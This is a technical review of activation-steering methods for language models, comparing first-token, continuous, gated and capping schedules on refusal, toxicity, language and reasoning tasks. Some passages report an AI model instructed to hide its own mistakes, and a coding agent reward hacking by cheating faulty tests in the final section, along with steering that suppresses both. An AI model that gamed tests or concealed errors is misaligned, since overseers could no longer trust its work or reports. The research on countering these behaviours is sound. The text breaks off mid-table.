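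The second version uses a small classifier to detect whether the reply has become harmful, based on the model's internal state at the inserted markers, without generating extra text. This is a form of selective steering. Undefended Gemma 2 almost never refused after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Training it on harmful openings raised the refusal rate to 47–61%, depending on the test set. The simpler check reached 79–94%, and the classifier reached at least 99.7%.

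Each classifier check takes about 25 milliseconds, roughly as long as generating one more token. Checking every 100 tokens therefore adds about 1% to the generation time, and checking every 25 adds about 4%. The simpler version can add up to 20 tokens per check, which is up to 20% more text when it checks every 100 tokens, but it needs no classifier and can work without access to the model's internal state.

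The classifier also seems to have little effect on harmless requests, flagging 0.4% of safe XSTest requests on Gemma 2. That figure counts only the replies that the check would stop. It leaves out the model's own refusals, which came to 14% of safe requests without the defense. A developer can find how many users will see a refusal by adding the two rates and subtracting any overlap. Some harmful text may also reach the user before the next check, which matters more when replies appear on screen as the model writes them.

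Gu and colleagues suggest combining first-token steering with protection for later tokens, but did not test the combination. It is the better plan for long replies, because steering the first token has little downside and the later protection can catch a reply that turns harmful after a safe opening.

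## Activation addition: one early push or a push at every token

Activation addition changes the model's internal state directly, whereas methods that steer a reply's first words do not. Later tokens can draw on the states of earlier ones through the key-value cache, so one early push might keep working even if the opening words stay the same. There is little evidence for this, however, and in most experiments a single push lasts if it changes the opening words enough to set the reply's direction, and otherwise has little effect.

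### How to make and add a steering vector

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, the internal state for that token. Texts with opposite qualities produce states that differ in fairly consistent ways, and researchers use the difference as a steering vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed only one pair of examples:

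1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run each prompt through the model and record its states at one layer.
3. Subtract the second set of states from the first, and multiply the result by a coefficient that sets the steering strength.
4. Run the user's prompt, add the result to the states of its first tokens at the same layer, and let the model continue normally.

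The model processes the prompt once, before it writes anything, so this is a single early push. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding a vector for weddings raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

Steering early can still make the text less fluent. With a vector for positive sentiment, Llama 3 continued 67% of negative film reviews positively, up from 42%, but perplexity rose from 6.1 to 15.2. A vector against toxic text had much smaller effects, lowering the toxicity score from 0.114 to 0.108 and raising perplexity from 6.3 to 6.7.

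Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed both the examples and the schedule. They used hundreds of multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that showed a behaviour and one that showed its opposite, and recorded the state at the answer letter:

steering vector = average of (state with the first answer − state with the second answer)

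"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" builds a steering vector by averaging the difference in activations over many pairs of contrasting examples, which removes the quirks of any one example. It then adds the vector, multiplied by a coefficient, at every token after the user's prompt. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, steering raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and of the answer that accepts correction from 0.57 to 0.83. Steering had no significant effect on MMLU scores, but larger coefficients made open-ended answers worse.

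Panickssery and colleagues criticise the earlier method for working inconsistently across behaviours and prompts. They replaced the single pair and moved to continuous steering at the same time, so we can't tell from their results which change helped. A system prompt asking for refusals also did better than the vector, scoring 0.95, and adding the vector to that prompt lowered the score to 0.92.

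### Four schedules on one model

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) compare schedules most directly, in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. They steered Mistral 7B, a chat model, towards four languages, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal style.

The researchers made each vector from 30 pairs of prompts. Each prompt contained four answered questions that showed the wanted property or its opposite, followed by a new question. They recorded the output of every attention head in every layer and computed a separate vector for each step of the reply. At step i, the program adds α × (vector for step i), where α is the steering strength. The table shows how α changes over a reply of M tokens, and its total over 100 tokens when it starts at 1.

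| Schedule | Strength at step i | Total over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First step only | α at i = 1, then 0 | 1 |
| Constant | α | 100 |
| Diminishing | α × (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1)) | 50 |
| Adaptive | recalculated at each step, at most 2 | varies |

The vectors themselves generally got weaker later in the reply, so even the constant schedule pushed somewhat harder at the start.

To measure the effect of steering, Scalena and colleagues used a language detector, a safety classifier (Llama Guard 2) and a formality classifier. For fluency, they first had the unsteered model answer with the example questions in its prompt. They then measured how much higher the perplexity of this reference answer was for the steered model, whose prompt had no examples. A lower excess perplexity means better fluency.

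First-step steering did poorly on most properties. The exceptions were safe and formal answers, which Mistral already gave by default.

| Target | Without steering | First step only | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, French, Spanish | absent | almost no effect | strong even at low α |
| Chinese | absent | almost no effect | needs a higher α |
| Safe | common | stays common | strong even at low α |
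| Unsafe | about 20% of replies | weak | rises with α, then turns to nonsense |
| Formal | common | stays common | strong at once, but fluency suffers |
| Informal | rare | weak | rises with α, but fluency suffers |

One example shows how first-step steering fails. The question asked for two types of desert biome, and the target language was Italian.

| Schedule | Reply | Excess perplexity |
|---|---|---|
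| First step only, α = 1 | Fluent English beginning "Due to the arid climate" | 26.75 |
| Constant, α = 1 | Good Italian beginning "Due tipi di biomi" | 2.57 |
| Diminishing, α = 1 | Good Italian, with the same opening | 2.33 |
| Constant, α = 4 | Broken Italian | 5.09 |

The first push produced the right opening word, "Due", which is Italian for "two". But "due" is also an English word, and once the steering stopped, the model continued in English.

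The score of 26.75 is high because a model about to answer in English assigns a very low probability to the Italian reference answer, not because the reply was clumsy. The broken Italian scores far better than the fluent English for the same reason. Excess perplexity therefore reflects both damaged fluency and failed steering, so a developer can't treat the figure for first-step steering as an alignment tax. The small gap between constant and diminishing steering also means little, because the paper's appendix gives different values for the same outputs and puts constant steering slightly ahead.

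On the same question, first-step steering toward French or Spanish again produced English at α = 1, but at 1.5 and above it produced the target language to the end. Italian failed at every strength up to 4. The French and Spanish words for "two", "deux" and "dos", can't begin an ordinary English sentence. This suggests that a first push can last if the word it produces can be continued only in the target language, but this is one question, and the averages over all questions are much less favourable.

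The range of strengths may also have put first-step steering at a disadvantage. All schedules used the same values of α, although a single push can usually be much stronger than a repeated one before the text breaks down. That can't explain every failure, because when the target was informal English, a first push of strength 2 or 3 already made the reply open with a stray phrase of transliterated Arabic.

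High strengths show what constant steering costs. Scalena and colleagues give the excess perplexity for a harmless question, about why animal rights activists object to the meat industry, while steering towards safe answers:

| α | First step only | Constant | Diminishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.48 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 7.12 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 207.75 | 5.81 |

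Every reply counted as safe, including the unsteered one, so the extra steering brought no measured gain in safety. At α = 4, the reply under constant steering no longer addressed the question at all. For the other properties too, diminishing steering usually kept the effect of constant steering and did less damage at the same α. Diminishing steering applies only half the total push, so part of its advantage may come from steering less rather than earlier.

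The adaptive schedule sets the steering strength, α, according to how much steering would change the next token. At each step, the program computes the model's next-token probabilities without steering and again with α = 2. It keeps the most likely tokens from both lists and measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The α for that step is this divergence, capped at 2. If the text so far already has the desired property, steering changes little and α falls close to zero.

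Scalena and colleagues tested this schedule on pairs of goals, such as answering unsafely and writing in Italian. In most cases it gave the best balance between effect and excess perplexity. The steering strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. When the target was a language, it dropped once the model had written a few complete words in that language. It sometimes rose again later at words closely tied to the target.

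This result supports front-loading more strongly than the first-step results count against it, because nobody programmed the schedule to steer early. It also indicates that "early" should mean a few words rather than one token. But the schedule needs two predictions to set the strength and a third to choose the word, so it would roughly triple the computation per token. A developer could instead run it on sample prompts, see where the strength drops, and set a simpler schedule to stop steering there.

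### Why the safety result says little about commitment

About 80% of Mistral's replies were safe without any steering. A push with no effect would score just as well, so the good result for first-step steering doesn't show that an early push committed the model to a safe reply.

Steering in the opposite direction, towards unsafe answers, leaves more room for an effect. On a question about misusing a prescription painkiller, constant steering produced an unsafe answer at every strength from 1 upwards, while first-step steering produced none. This is weak evidence about pushing a model towards refusal, because the single push had to overcome the model's safety training, and the steered replies opened with phrases such as "To answer your question directly", which can lead to either a safe or an unsafe answer.

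A better test uses harmful requests that the model would often answer. Zhu and Zhu ran one on OLMo 3 7B, using HarmBench for the harmful requests and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to measure capability. They always started steering at the last prompt token, kept the layer and direction the same, and varied how long the steering lasted. As in their overall results, steering a few tokens gave most of the control. Steering for longer added a modest amount of control and lowered capability further.

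In one of their examples, they steered only the last prompt token, and the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. In the Italian example, first-step steering acted at about the same point but failed. The most likely reason for the difference is the word "Sorry", since few replies that begin with it go on to help.

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat the sentence "It is snowing" while they steered it towards the past tense. A push at the last prompt token had no effect, but a push one token later, just before the verb, produced "It was snowing." The word "It" fits both tenses, so it didn't commit the sentence to the past tense, and too little of the earlier push remained one token later to change the verb. Late or prolonged steering could change the topic or break the sentence.

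This case study covered only two tenses and three sentences per task, but it suggests a useful rule of pushing just before the word that commits the model to a behaviour. That word usually comes first in a refusal but may come much later in other behaviours, in which case an early push will miss it.

### One edit to the key-value cache

Belitsky and colleagues edit the key-value cache once, before the reply begins, in a method they call cache steering. They used it to make small models reason step by step, so their results concern reasoning, not safety.

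The contrasting prompts contained solved problems, with the reasoning written out in one version and only the answers in the other. Belitsky and colleagues recorded the keys and values for the last prompt token in every layer, averaged the differences, and added them to the cache for a new question:

new key = key + cₖ × key vector

new value = value + cᵥ × value vector

The two coefficients set the steering strength. The model normally uses the last prompt token to choose its first word before that token's cache entry can be edited. The program therefore appends a neutral token, such as a line break, so that the edited token comes before the one the model uses to choose its first word.

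Belitsky and colleagues compared this with contrastive activation addition at every new token. The accuracies below are averages of their results over six models, from 360 million to 8 billion parameters. The prompt in the third column was "Let's think step by step".

| Test | No steering | Prompt | Steering every token | One cache edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 59.9% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
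| CommonsenseQA | 55.8% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 65.9% | 68.2% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| GSM8K | 49.1% | 50.9% | 49.6% | 49.1% |

The single cache edit beat continuous steering in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and test. Three of the five losses were on GSM8K. Qwen2-0.5B solved 18.0% of the problems with the edit and 23.8% with continuous steering, Llama 3.2 3B solved 67.2% and 68.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 75.8% and 76.5%. Both Llama models also did slightly worse with the edit than with no steering. The plain prompt, which a developer can add in seconds, had a higher average than the cache edit on two of the four tests, including GSM8K.

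The unsteered model and the edited one both took about 10 milliseconds per token, and continuous steering took about 15. Adding one vector requires little arithmetic, so much of the slowdown probably came from the software that interrupts each step. A better implementation might remove that overhead.

Time per token also doesn't show how long someone waits for an answer, because the wait depends on the length of the reply too. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 156 tokens on average without steering and 297 with the cache edit, which nearly doubles the time and computing per reply. The longer replies were intended, because the edit was meant to elicit written reasoning. A safety edit that produced short refusals would instead reduce the time and computing per reply.

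Belitsky and colleagues describe cache steering as robust to its settings. On one model and test, accuracy changed by only a few points as they varied the coefficients and the number of examples. But the gain from steering was also only a few points, so a poor setting can easily erase it, though it won't ruin the text. The unsteered model scored 53.7%, and the steered one fell below 52% when the value coefficient went above 8. Continuous activation steering was more fragile, and small changes in strength could make it fail completely.

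One early edit can still oversteer. In a separate experiment, Belitsky and colleagues tried to make a model state a strategy and then carry it out. All the replies began with "Strategy:", but half repeated the word in a loop. The researchers had not tuned the steering strength for that style.

The comparison supports cache steering and shows that continuous steering isn't always necessary, but it doesn't establish that stopping early caused the gain, because the two methods differ in more than timing. The cache edit changed every layer, while the continuous method changed one, and they act on different parts of the model.

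### A push at every paragraph break

Some behaviours recur within a single reply. Models that write out their reasoning often break off to recheck a step, with words such as "Wait" or "But", and much of this checking changes nothing. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered the Qwen3 models towards less of it.

Vitenko made the vector in an unusual way. One trained model describes an internal state in words, and another rebuilds a state from such a description. At 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description so that it predicted the next step of the solution instead. The average difference between the states rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions became the steering vector. During generation, the program adds it at paragraph breaks:

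steered state = state + α × (length of the state) × vector

The vector has length 1, so at α = 1 the push is as large as the state. Paragraph breaks make up only 3–5% of the tokens.

On GSM8K, this cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's output by 45.8% and its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On harder mathematics, it cut output by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.1 points. On competition problems, models of four sizes lost between 3.2 and 7 points of accuracy, which suggests that some of the checks had been useful. On another set of mathematics problems, halving the steering strength kept over nine tenths of the reduction in output and roughly halved the accuracy loss, from 3.1 points to 1.6.

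The effect didn't fade as the answers went on. In an earlier version of the experiment, Vitenko steered 120 answers at every paragraph break and counted how many paragraphs began with doubt. Among the 31st to 50th paragraphs, 46.8% began with doubt without steering, and none did with it. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

That result shows that repeated steering keeps working, but it doesn't show how long a single push would last. A second experiment comes closer to measuring that. Vitenko ran the text of 789 steered answers, 1.93 million tokens in all, through the model with and without the pushes. The pushes changed the probability of the token immediately after a steered break by a median factor of 793. They could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and that effect was very small. The median factor was 1.00, and the change was less than 20% for 99.1% of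 these tokens.

Starting early made little difference either. In a test on 200 questions, unsteered answers averaged 3,856 tokens. Steering from the first paragraph break cut that by 48.6%, and leaving the first 1,024 tokens unsteered still cut it by 44.2%. Doubt can arise anew at each break, so steering that starts late misses only the earlier breaks.

A prompt at the start to solve problems concisely did surprisingly well, saving 34.9% of tokens on GSM8K with almost no loss of accuracy. On the 322 questions the model found harder, the prompt raised accuracy to 2.8 points above the result with repeated pushes. It saved fewer tokens than the pushes did, so the comparison isn't at equal effect, but words at the start of the context can clearly influence choices far into a solution.

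### What carries the effect forward

Belitsky and colleagues changed whole replies by editing the cache once, while Vitenko found that edited cache entries had little effect on later tokens. These results conflict less than they seem to.

The results differ partly because the two experiments measured different things. Belitsky and colleagues let the edited model write freely. Its replies often began by setting out the problem ("To understand why..."), where the unsteered model stated its answer immediately. Once a reply has opened this way, the model would probably go on reasoning even with a clean cache. Vitenko's replay used identical text in both runs, so steering could not act by changing the words. If most of the effect comes through the opening words, we should expect both results.

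The edits also differed in place and size. Cache steering changes the keys and values of the last prompt token in all layers. Belitsky and colleagues think that this token gathers information about the whole prompt, which would make later tokens likely to attend to it. Vitenko changed the state at one layer, at line-break tokens. According to Zhu and Zhu's formula for a single attention head, a push influences later tokens in proportion to how much they attend to the pushed token, so the effect of the same kind of edit can range from large to almost none depending on where it is made.

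The median of 1.00 may also miss an effect on the tokens that matter. Most words inside a paragraph are easy to predict and would stay the same whatever the cache contained. The important decisions come right after the breaks, and Vitenko steered every break in that experiment. Nobody has yet measured whether traces of ten earlier pushes would change the decision at an eleventh, unsteered break.

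Another experiment makes it less likely that a push puts the model into a new, self-sustaining mode. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the model had already turned the push into a changed decision, the subtraction should not have removed the effect. In all fourteen cases it did, unless it came late in the network, around the 22nd to 24th layer in a Qwen model and the 18th to 25th in a Llama model. The experiment covers layers within one step, not effects on later steps, but it suggests that a push remains little more than an added vector through most of the network.

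The best-supported explanation for lasting effects is therefore that the words already written sustain them, though no experiment has settled this for cache steering. One could test it directly by editing the cache, letting the model write 20 tokens, restoring the original entries, recomputing the entries for those 20 tokens and letting the model continue. If the reply stays the same, the words were enough to sustain the effect. The result matters for any service that rebuilds the cache between messages.

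### When one early push is enough

A single push at the end of the prompt is worth trying when the behaviour depends on one decision, the model makes that decision in its first few words, and those words rule out the alternative. Refusing a plainly harmful request meets all three conditions. Writing in a given language meets them only if the first word belongs to no other language the model might use. The push should be as strong as possible while leaving harmless replies intact, and a developer has to find that strength separately from the best strength for continuous steering.

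If the first word is ambiguous, the developer should keep steering until a few complete words show the target behaviour, then stop or taper off. Scalena and colleagues' results favour tapering over a constant push, especially when nobody can tune the strength for each request.

One push is a poor choice for behaviour that is determined at many points in a response, such as whether each paragraph of a long answer includes a dangerous detail. Such behaviour needs a push at each point, or an instruction that stays in the context. Vitenko's results suggest that pushing only at those points can be enough, which takes far fewer pushes than steering at every token.

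A failed early push is easy to overlook because the text usually reads well. The reply may open with the right word and then return to what the model would have written anyway, as in the Italian example. A reply can therefore have low perplexity and a correct first token even when the push has failed completely. To detect this, a classifier has to score the later part of the reply separately, on requests where the unsteered model usually misbehaves. A switch-off test shows how quickly the effect disappears. When the push is too strong, the damage tends to appear at the start, as a repeated opening word or a phrase unrelated to the question. If the effect of weak pushes doesn't last and strong ones already damage the opening, raising the strength further won't help, and the steering has to continue for longer.

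## Activation steering only at the tokens that need it

When the effect of early steering wears off, a developer can use a gate instead of steering every token. A gate is a rule that decides when to steer. The program checks the model's internal state throughout the reply and steers only where the state looks wrong, so it can respond to problems that start late.

Some gates check only once whether to steer. In conditional steering, which Bruce Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, the program compares the model's activations on the prompt with a direction that represents a condition, such as a harmful request. If the match is close enough, it steers the whole reply, and otherwise it doesn't steer. Harmless requests avoid the alignment tax unless the gate flags them by mistake. But flagged requests are steered at every token, with all the side effects, and a reply that turns harmful after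 a harmless-looking prompt isn't steered. A gate that checks again at every token can avoid both problems.

### The token budget

To compare gates fairly, Eshraghi and colleagues give each one the same steering vector, layer, strength and token budget, p (the share of tokens it may steer), so the gates differ only in which tokens they pick.

Most gates compute a number at each token and steer when it crosses a threshold. Eshraghi and colleagues adjust the threshold on 100 held-out texts until the gate steers the intended share of tokens. They do this with steering switched on, because steering at one token changes the states that the gate measures next. On new prompts, every gate stayed within four percentage points of its intended share.

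Steering a fixed share of tokens suits research better than deployment. A live system should steer almost no tokens in a harmless reply and perhaps many in a harmful one. Its developer should therefore choose the gate's threshold based on how often it fires wrongly or fails to fire, and let the share of steered tokens vary.

### Random tokens

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (July 2026), by much the same team, tested choosing which tokens to steer at random, without using any information about them. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxic text achieved by steering all of them. Inducing fear or sadness required steering more tokens, about 70% for three quarters of the full effect.

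On Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition both rose as the gate steered more tokens. The team's November paper reports results for the same coin-flip rule and the same model, this time answering ordinary instructions. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 25.6 with a random fifth of the tokens steered, 30.2 with half, 39.9 with four fifths and 41.2 with all of them. Steering a random half of the tokens therefore raised perplexity by about 40% as much as steering all of them. The share of repeated three-token sequences rose from 1% without steering to 4% with half the tokens steered and 9% with all of them.

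The July paper also includes a schedule that resembles front-loading. For each text, the program steers the first 32 or 64 input tokens as a block with probability p, and otherwise leaves the text unsteered. At p = 0.5, steering random tokens produced about twice as much fear on the Llama model as steering the 32-token block. This is a poor test of early steering because half of the texts received no steering at that setting. The test also used the strength that worked best for steering every token, which puts brief steering at a disadvantage.

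### A projection test and a feedback controller

In the November paper, Eshraghi and colleagues build the steering vector with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an internal state as a long list of features. Most of these features are zero, and many are recognisable as concepts. The researchers take the ten features that differ most between 200 texts showing the behaviour and 200 neutral ones, add up their directions and scale the result to length 1.

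To test a token, the program projects the token's state onto this vector, which takes one multiplication and one addition per number in the state. When the aim is to suppress a behaviour, the program reverses the sign, so a high projection always means the state is already aligned with the target. The projection gate steers a token if its projection is at or below a threshold.

This gate has no memory. It treats a single odd token in an otherwise good passage in the same way as one token in a long drift off target. The second gate, a feedback controller, keeps a running average of how far the reply has been from the target:

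error = target − standardised projection

average error = (1 − β) × previous average error + β × error

steering probability = p₀ + κₚ × error + κᵢ × average error

The program standardises the projection by expressing it in standard deviations from its usual value. It limits the probability to between 0 and 1, then steers the token with that probability. Eshraghi and colleagues set the target to 0.75, β to 0.2, κₚ to 1 and κᵢ to 0.2, and adjust p₀ to meet the budget. With β at 0.2, the average covers roughly the last five tokens.

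Suppose p₀ is 0 and the current error is 0.5. If the reply was exactly on target until now, the average error is 0.1 and the steering probability is 0.5 + 0.02 = 52%. If the error has been 0.5 for a long time, the average is also 0.5 and the probability is 60%. At these settings, past errors change the probability modestly, and the controller responds mainly to the current token.

Feedback can also go wrong by overshooting, so that steering switches on and off too sharply. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that theirs settles down if the model's response to steering is linear:

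next projection = φ × current projection + (1 − φ) × resting level + g × push + noise

Here the push is 1 if the program steers the token and 0 if not, and g is how far one push moves the next token's projection. The number φ is the fraction of a push's effect that persists from one token to the next, so if φ is 0.5, the effect halves at every token. With the settings above, the sufficient condition for stability is that g is no larger than φ, so a strong push is riskier when its effect fades quickly. The proof applies only to this simplified model of steering, so stability on real text isn't guaranteed, but a developer who estimates φ and g can use the condition to rule out poor settings.

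### How much the choice of tokens matters

To measure the alignment tax, Eshraghi and colleagues applied the vector against toxicity while Gemma 2 2B answered 200 ordinary instructions. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each steered answer against the unsteered one. A win rate above 50% means the judge chose the steered answer more often.

| Gate | Tokens steered | Perplexity | Win rate: GPT-5 mini / Sonnet 4.6 |
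|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 23.0 | – |
| Every token | 100% | 41.2 | 43.2% / 44.9% |
| Random | 50% | 30.2 | 50.1% / 52.3% |
| Uncertain tokens | 50% | 28.1 | 54.0% / 54.0% |
| Projection | 50% | 24.5 | 57.1% / 56.4% |
| Feedback controller | 50% | 23.9 | 56.2% / 55.6% |
| Feedback controller | 80% | 26.5 | 51.0% / 52.6% |

When the controller steered half of the tokens, perplexity was barely higher than without steering. In the last row, the controller steered four fifths of the tokens and raised perplexity by only 3.5, whereas steering the remaining fifth as well raised it by another 14.7. Steering a random four fifths raised perplexity nearly as much as steering every token. Most of the harm thus seems to come from steering tokens that already agree with the target, which a projection test avoids.

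Surprisingly, the steered answers were better than the unsteered ones. Both models in the study are base models that were not trained as assistants, so their ordinary answers leave plenty of room for improvement, and the gain may not appear on a chat model. With every gate, the program also restores each steered state to its original length, limits its projection and discourages repeated words. Plain activation addition without these safeguards could do more harm.

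The effect on behaviour was measured in separate tests of steering towards fear or sadness. The controller achieved 89–92% of the full effect while steering about half of the tokens. That figure does not apply to toxicity, so it can't be paired with the perplexity of 23.9 in the table. Emotional steering also did more harm to ordinary answers. When the controller steered half of the tokens towards fear, Gemma's perplexity was 25.4, compared with 48.6 when every token was steered. The controller's answers won only 44.6% and 46.2% of the comparisons, while answers with every token steered won 38.4% and 39.6%. The pattern was much the same for sadness on Llama 3.1 8B.

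For toxicity, the clearest figures come from Eshraghi and colleagues' ablation of the controller. Each version steered half of the tokens in Gemma's continuations (up to 64 tokens) of toxic prompts. The perplexity of these texts is on a different scale from that of the answers above.

| Version | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 8.4 |
| Constant probability | 0.12 | 9.8 |
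| Average error only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Using the current error gave most of the gain over a coin flip. Adding memory brought another 0.03, not much more than the variation between runs (about 0.02). The controller's advantage is clearest at small budgets, where both it and the projection gate changed behaviour two to three times as much as the random and uncertainty gates. For most purposes, the simpler projection gate is the sensible place to start.

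With a budget of one fifth of tokens, the gate that steers uncertain tokens had the highest win rate, 58.6%, as judged by GPT-5 mini. But it was also among the weakest at changing behaviour, so this win rate does not come from a comparison of gates that changed behaviour equally.

This comparison does not test front-loading, because none of its gates steers only the first tokens. Such a gate would be easy to add. With replies of 128 tokens and a budget of one fifth, it would steer roughly the first 26 tokens. Refusals depend heavily on their opening words, so this gate might do well on safety even if it did badly on fear or sadness.

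### Steering where the model is uncertain

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* does include a gate for the first tokens. It starts from the idea that a reply can go wrong only where the model has a real choice to make. At most tokens the next word is nearly certain, and at a few "junctions" several continuations are plausible. The gate measures this uncertainty as entropy:

entropy = −Σ (probability of each token × log of that probability)

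A threshold of about 1.0 worked best for most of the models and goals. With natural logarithms, that is the uncertainty of choosing between two or three equally likely tokens.

At a junction, the method changes the next-token probabilities and not the internal state. A second model, the value model, estimates how good the reply is likely to be after each of the ten most probable tokens. The method then multiplies each token's probability by e^(β × value), where β sets the steering strength, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

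Skipping tokens saves a lot of computation here because the value model must score ten candidates for each steered token. If the value model is as large as the main one, steering every token adds about ten times the computation of ordinary generation, and steering a fifth of them adds about two times. Activation steering only adds a vector to the internal state, which takes almost no computation, so its gate mainly protects quality.

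A separate reward model, which rates whole replies, usually gave the highest scores when the program steered between 20% and 80% of the tokens. Steering about 20% matched generating eight complete replies and keeping the best, with roughly a quarter of the computation. At 20–40%, the Qwen3 base models matched their assistant-trained versions on most of the tests. Llama base models matched theirs on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, because their text was less coherent to begin with.

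Steering every token did the most harm when the guidance was unreliable. With two older methods of estimating value, it improved Qwen3-1.7B's score on harmful requests but lowered its score on ordinary instructions from 1.81 to −2.94 with one method and −9.57 with the other. According to the paper, this happens because estimation errors make up most of the signal at tokens where the choice hardly matters. The expected damage at such a token is about β²σ²/2, where β is the steering strength and σ is the typical size of the error, so it grows with the square of the steering strength, as in Wolf and colleagues' theory of activation addition.

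On harmful requests, steering only the first tokens was competitive with the uncertainty gate at low budgets, but adding more tokens soon stopped helping. On ordinary instructions, early steering did worse than the gate. Although the uncertainty gate could choose any token, it mostly chose early ones on harmful requests and spread its choices more evenly on ordinary instructions. This concentration on early tokens for harmful requests agrees with the adaptive schedule of Scalena and colleagues, which also steered most strongly near the start.

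The gate comparison used two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, 100 prompts of each kind and replies of at most 256 tokens. It relied on reward scores and did not separately test mathematics, code or over-refusal. It also does not settle whether uncertainty is a better signal than projection. The uncertainty gate did worse in Eshraghi and colleagues' comparison, but it was used there without its value model. It also lagged by one token, because the model computes its next-token probabilities only after the layer where steering happens.

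### Uniform and selective steering over many turns

The best evidence from longer conversations comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to hide its own mistakes or dismiss people in distress, then steered the model back towards honesty or compassion.

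A simple classifier, trained on the model's states in good and bad replies, supplied both the steering direction and a boundary between the two kinds of state. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. The two selective methods act only when a token's projection, ρ, is below the boundary, m:

- The target method moves the projection to a fixed value well inside the good range.
- The mirror method adds 2α × (m − ρ), where α sets the strength.

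At α = 1, the mirror method places the projection as far above the boundary as it was below it. Herbster and colleagues mostly used higher values of α. If the boundary is 0 and α is 4, a projection of −1 becomes 7 and a projection of −0.1 becomes 0.7, so tokens that barely fail the test are shifted only slightly. The target method moves both projections to the same value.

A language model scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100, and MMLU measured capability.

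| Method | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

The mirror method had the lowest alignment tax but also restored the least honesty and compassion, so the table doesn't compare the methods at equal effect. A later test on toxicity comes closer to doing so. Uniform steering raised a non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0, the target method to 83.1 and the mirror method to 79.0. At that strength, uniformly steered answers to ordinary instructions won only 6% of comparisons with unsteered ones, while the selective methods stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength tried. The win rates come from a slightly different layer than the toxicity scores, but that is unlikely to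 explain such a large gap.

Herbster and colleagues then ran 20 conversations of five turns about concealed failures and 40 of ten turns with a distressed user. All three methods kept their effect on behaviour to the end, but the alignment tax grew under uniform steering. In the distressed-user conversations, uniformly steered text became less coherent from turn to turn, and repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn nine. The mirror method showed no such rise, and the target method fell in between. Uniform steering also reused the most sentences from earlier turns. A test on single replies would miss much of this damage because it builds up as the model processes its own steered text.

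The methods above steered the prompt as well as the reply. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply, uniform steering raised honesty to 38 instead of 75, and the selective methods reached 42. This suggests that much of the benefit depends on changing how the model processes the malicious instructions before it replies. They did not test steering only the prompt, so it is unclear how much steering the reply adds. A developer facing hostile instructions should at least include the prompt in the steered tokens.

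On Qwen3.6-27B, the selective methods lowered MMLU scores by at most about 2.5 points, but uniform steering restored more honesty, scoring 80 compared with 66 for the target method and 54 for the mirror method. Uniform steering may therefore be the better choice when the effect on behaviour matters most. The same honesty direction and boundary also worked on a Llama model that further training had made less honest. The target method raised that model's score on an honesty benchmark from 46.2% to 79.4%, and the mirror method raised it to 74.6%.

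### Activation capping

Activation capping limits how far a state can go in an unwanted direction. Christina Lu and colleagues used it in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) to keep chat models close to their default assistant persona. If v is a direction of length 1 and p is the state's projection onto it, the rule is

new state = state − max(0, p − τ) × v

where τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 5. A token at 8 comes down to 5, while a token at 3 stays where it is. Capping never moves a state past the threshold, so a token that barely crosses it hardly changes. The same idea can also work in reverse, with a floor that raises states that are too low.

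Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, applied capping to a coding agent that ran for up to 120 turns. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect. Meek and colleagues noticed that projections onto the hacking direction became volatile shortly before the agent cheated. A cap suits sudden spikes because it removes the peaks and leaves the rest unchanged.

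They built the direction from passages in which Qwen3.5-27B decided to cheat and passages in which it refused to. They tested the agent on 30 programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and on the original versions of the same tasks to check capability. They ran each task twice.

| Method | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
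| No steering | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
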